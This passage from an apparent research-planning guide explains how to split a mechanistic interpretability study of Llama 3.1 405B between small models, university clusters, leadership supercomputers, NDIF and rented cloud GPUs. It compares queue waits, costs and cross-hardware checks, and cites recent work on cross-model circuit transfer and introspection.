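A shared service can also lose its host machine. NDIF runs on Delta, and as of December 2025, ACCESS's *CiDeR Resource Detail* listed Delta's GPU nodes as in production until 31 August 2027. If NDIF had no successor host by then, its users could run the same NNsight code on their own nodes by removing `remote=True`, but they would again have to wait in the queue and load the model themselves.

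## Dividing a study between a small cluster and a leadership machine

A researcher who wants to load a model without NDIF can use machines other than Frontier and Aurora. Many university clusters, the National Science Foundation's machines and some cloud providers schedule jobs with Slurm. Comparing their wait times with those on Frontier and Aurora helps show how much of the difficulty comes from batch scheduling and how much from the rules of leadership machines.

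### Limits and waits on other clusters

DeltaAI, NCSA's newer machine, has 152 nodes with four 96 GB GPUs each. Its production and interactive queues use the same nodes and the same scheduler, but their waits are very different. ACCESS's *DeltaAI* and ACCESS's *Delta GPU* give these averages for the 30 days to 26 October 2026:

| Queue | GPU memory per node | Longest job | Average wait | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
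| DeltaAI, production | 384 GB | 48 h | 2.6 h | 0–34.9 h |
| DeltaAI, interactive | 384 GB | 2 h | 0.1 h | 0–1.6 h |
| Delta A100, production | 160 GB | 48 h | 5.1 h | 0–29.9 h |
| Delta A100, interactive | 160 GB | 1 h | 0.1 h | 0–0.6 h |
| Delta H200, production | 1,128 GB | 48 h | 4.8 h | 0–74.3 h |
| Delta H200, interactive | 1,128 GB | 1 h | 0.3 h | 0–4 h |

At these averages, the five-step search for the Eiffel Tower's layer, submitted as five separate jobs, would wait a total of 13 hours in DeltaAI's production queue or half an hour in its interactive queue. The interactive queue is faster because it limits each job to four nodes, limits each user to 8 node-hours of running jobs, and has a higher charge than the production queue.

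The ranges probably describe daily averages, since ACCESS lists run times of only 0.1 to 2 hours for DeltaAI's production queue, where jobs may last 48 hours. Some individual jobs must therefore have waited longer than the table suggests.

University clusters vary just as much. *By the Numbers* reports that 91% of jobs at the Ohio Supercomputer Center started within 30 minutes in fiscal 2025, but that figure covers all jobs, many of which probably needed no GPU. The University of Virginia's *Wait Time in the Queue* warns that a job requesting A100 GPUs may wait so long that a slower GPU would finish the work sooner. NC State University's *Slurm Partitions and Resources* lists a class in which GPU jobs of up to two hours get higher priority and can use idle GPUs belonging to partner groups. Frontier, by contrast, favors very large jobs.

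A researcher can also rent a cluster with no other users, where jobs would start as soon as nodes were free. The cloud provider Nebius offers managed Slurm at no charge beyond the hardware, according to its *AI Cloud pricing*, so the scripts would look much the same as on Frontier.

Batch scheduling therefore works for short loops if the facility sets aside a queue for them or the researcher has the nodes to themselves. Memory is harder to find. The University of Chicago's *AI Cluster* lists 14 H100 GPUs in the computer science department's cluster as of May 2026. Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit form would occupy 11 of them.

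### Exploring on a small model

A researcher can avoid much of the waiting by using large nodes only for the parts of a study that need them. To find where Llama 3.1 405B represents a landmark, they could start with Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU. On the University of Washington's Tillicum cluster, a full H200 costs $0.90 an hour and a seventh of one costs about 13 cents, according to the university's *Scheduling & Monitoring Jobs*. That seventh has at most 20 GB of memory, so the 8B model's 16 GB of weights would barely fit.

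It helps to choose a small model from the same family. The two Llama models tokenize text the same way, so "Colosseum" occupies the same positions in both. With a model from a different family, a patch could land on the wrong token.

Both models also use grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share part of their computation. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared the circuits, or sets of components that carry out a particular task, in models with and without it. The circuits were much more concentrated in the models with grouped-query attention, and the type of attention affected concentration more than the number of parameters did. The models compared came from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, which also differ in other ways, so attention may not be the whole explanation.

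Before moving to the large model, the researcher should settle the prompts and the measurement and write down a prediction. Layers can be matched roughly by depth, so an effect at layer 16 of 32 predicts one near layer 63 of 126. Attention heads are harder to match because the small model has 1,024 and the large one has 16,128.

The prediction may well fail. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a mapping from the important components of a small model to those of a larger one, and scored the predicted components by how well they reproduced the full model's behavior. From a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 3-billion-parameter one, the mapping averaged 0.44 on tasks left out of its training, compared with 0.25 for a random mapping and only 0.38 for a standard search of the larger model itself.

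That is encouraging for models close in size, but the predictions were worse for Qwen2.5 and across larger gaps, and going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters is an increase of about 50 times. Venkatesh also found that, within the Qwen2.5 family, circuits for recalling facts changed abruptly above a certain size and narrowed to a single bottleneck. The Eiffel Tower search also involves recalling a fact, so a similar change could make its prediction wrong.

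Llama 3.1 70B is a useful intermediate test. It fits on two of Tillicum's H200s, which the cluster's interactive class offers for up to eight hours. Checking whether its results differ from the 8B model's costs less than $15. If they do, the researcher should explore further on the 70B model before using anything larger.

### Checking the code on the large model

The next stage needs the full model for an hour or two. One H200 node on Delta can hold it, and the average wait for an interactive session was about 18 minutes. If loading took as long as Wang and colleagues measured on Aurora, however, only 22 to 29 minutes of an hour-long session would remain.

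DeltaAI allows two hours, and the model would have to span three of its nodes. This makes it a better rehearsal for Frontier, where the code also has to work across nodes.

Two patches with known results can catch many errors. Patching a prompt's activations back into the same prompt should leave the output unchanged. Copying the last token's final-layer activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt to the Colosseum prompt should change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", because no later layer can change it back. The researcher should also record the loading time, the time per patch and the peak memory use, since the length of the sweep depends on them.

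Code that works on one machine can fail on another. Delta and DeltaAI mainly use NVIDIA GPUs, Frontier uses AMD and Aurora uses Intel. Ordinary PyTorch code usually runs on all three types of GPU, but a library that includes compiled NVIDIA code won't run on the AMD or Intel ones. DeltaAI has ARM processors, so programs and containers built for the x86 processors in Delta or Frontier have to be rebuilt to run on it.

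A less obvious problem is that the same patch can give slightly different numbers on the two machines. Their GPUs may add numbers in a different order, and with 16-bit rounding the order affects the result. If "Paris" and "Rome" are almost tied, the answer can flip. To see how much variation to expect from rounding, the researcher can repeat some patches on one machine with a different batch size, which also changes the rounding. A much larger difference between machines probably means a bug.

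Delta has one node with AMD GPUs, where interactive jobs waited about six minutes on average. AMD also runs a cluster with a 30-minute development queue for a single MI210, according to AMD's *Running Jobs*. The MI210 is from the same generation as Frontier's GPUs, so running a small model there should expose most AMD-specific problems. The last check has to happen on Frontier, where a two-node debug job can rerun 20 patches from the earlier session and compare the scores.

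### Running the planned sweep

The list of patches, including the prompts held back for checking the result, should be final by this point. On Frontier, the 11-hour sweep fits in the extended partition, or in the default class if ten copies of the model share the work.

But this sweep doesn't need a leadership machine. One H200 node on Delta could run it well within the 48-hour limit, after an average wait of 4.8 hours. Frontier is more useful for collecting activations from a billion tokens. At the same 30% of peak speed assumed for Frontier, one H200 node would need about 95 hours, or two jobs of nearly 48 hours each. A hundred Frontier nodes would need five hours.

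With many copies running, one can crash and leave an unnoticed gap in the results, and another can load the wrong version of the weights and still produce plausible numbers. Each copy should therefore start with the same unpatched prompt so that the researcher can compare their answers. The researcher should also check the results against the list and rerun anything missing while the weights and software are still in place.

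### Analyzing the results elsewhere

The sweep covers 126,000 patched examples. Storing the ten most likely answers for each example takes about 100 bytes, so the results total about 13 MB, and a laptop can handle the rest of the analysis.

One layer's activations from a billion tokens take up 33 TB, which would take more than six days to copy at 60 MB per second. It makes more sense to train the sparse autoencoder on Frontier and copy only the active features. If 100 features are active per token, and each needs 8 bytes for its index and strength, they take up 800 GB. The researcher also has to move anything worth keeping before OLCF deletes it after 90 days.

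The most common difficulty at this stage is that the results raise a good new question that needs new interventions. For example, if many patches produce "Italy", the researcher will want to find where the model represents the country. A researcher who has kept a few node-hours and a working copy of the software can run another short session with the large model. The results file should record the exact weights, number format and software versions, or the new numbers may not be comparable with the old ones.

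### Behavior found only in the largest models

This division fails if the small model doesn't show the behavior, because exploration, which takes the most runs, then also needs the large model.

Introspection looked like such a case. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic researchers added the activations for a concept, such as bread, to a Claude model while it was running, then asked the model about its internal state. The models could sometimes report that something had been added. Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect the internals of those models.

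*Latent Introspection* (2026) then found a similar ability in an open model with 32 billion parameters, small enough for one DeltaAI GPU. When simply asked whether a concept had been added, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% with an added concept and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also explained how a model might detect such a change, the probability with an added concept rose to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

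Model size still made some difference in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). A prompt that demanded a rigid answer format suppressed concept detection in a 27-billion-parameter model but not in one with 235 billion. Training also mattered, since before the smaller model was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect a concept about as often when none was present as when one was. Researchers should therefore try several prompts on medium-sized, assistant-trained models before concluding that they need the largest ones.

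If Llama 3.1 405B is the smallest model that works, the 12 hours of exploration in the study plan could run in several places:

| Option | Cost of 12 hours | Wait | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | free | no batch queue | NNsight only; NDIF chooses the models |
| Perlmutter interactive, 3 larger nodes | 36 node-hours | 6 minutes, or the request fails | any code, 4-hour sessions |
| Frontier extended, 2 nodes | 24 node-hours | no published average | any code, up to 24 hours |
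| Delta interactive, 8 H200s | 288 A100-hours or more | 18 minutes on average, 12 times | any code, 1-hour sessions |
| Tillicum, 8 H200s | $86 | no published average | any code, up to 24 hours |
| Nebius, 8 H200s | $518 | none if GPUs are available | any code, no fixed limit |

The Delta figure uses the rate in ACCESS's *NCSA Delta GPU (Delta GPU)*, which counts an H200 hour as three A100 hours. Delta may charge a higher rate for interactive jobs, as DeltaAI does. Tillicum is by far the cheapest option that charges money, but the university runs it for its own researchers.

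Nebius charged $5.40 per H200 per hour in late November 2026, or $43.20 an hour for the eight GPUs. A four-hour session costs $173, most of which pays for the researcher's thinking time. The session's eight minutes of computing account for less than $6. Nebius also rents interruptible H200s from $0.79 an hour, but the researcher has to reload the model if they are interrupted.

Cloud prices have been rising quickly. The same H200 cost $3.50 an hour in October 2025 (Nebius, 2025), so a fixed budget now buys about a third fewer hours. Paying also doesn't guarantee prompt access. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported early in the year that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU.

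Amazon's cloud service lets customers reserve GPUs for a future date. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists eight H200s at $47.76 to $54.92 an hour, with the rates due for revision in October 2026. Customers pay in advance for at least a day, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, so even one four-hour session would cost more than $1,100. One long day of exploration would use the money better than three separate afternoons.

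For most researchers studying Llama 3.1 405B, NDIF is the sensible place to start. Perlmutter's interactive class is the next option if the experiment needs code that NDIF can't run. Renting makes sense when a deadline is close and the study needs only a few sessions. Renting for four hours every working day would cost about $3,500 a month.

There are fewer options for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Delta allows only one H200 node per job, and one node is too small even for the 4-bit version. Four DeltaAI nodes could hold the weights with 46 GB to spare across 16 GPUs, which is probably too little to run experiments. Nebius rents a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs, which has enough memory, for $76 an hour. Four Frontier nodes or three nodes in Aurora's capacity queue would also leave room for experiments, but the researcher would need node-hours and would have to wait for the job to start.
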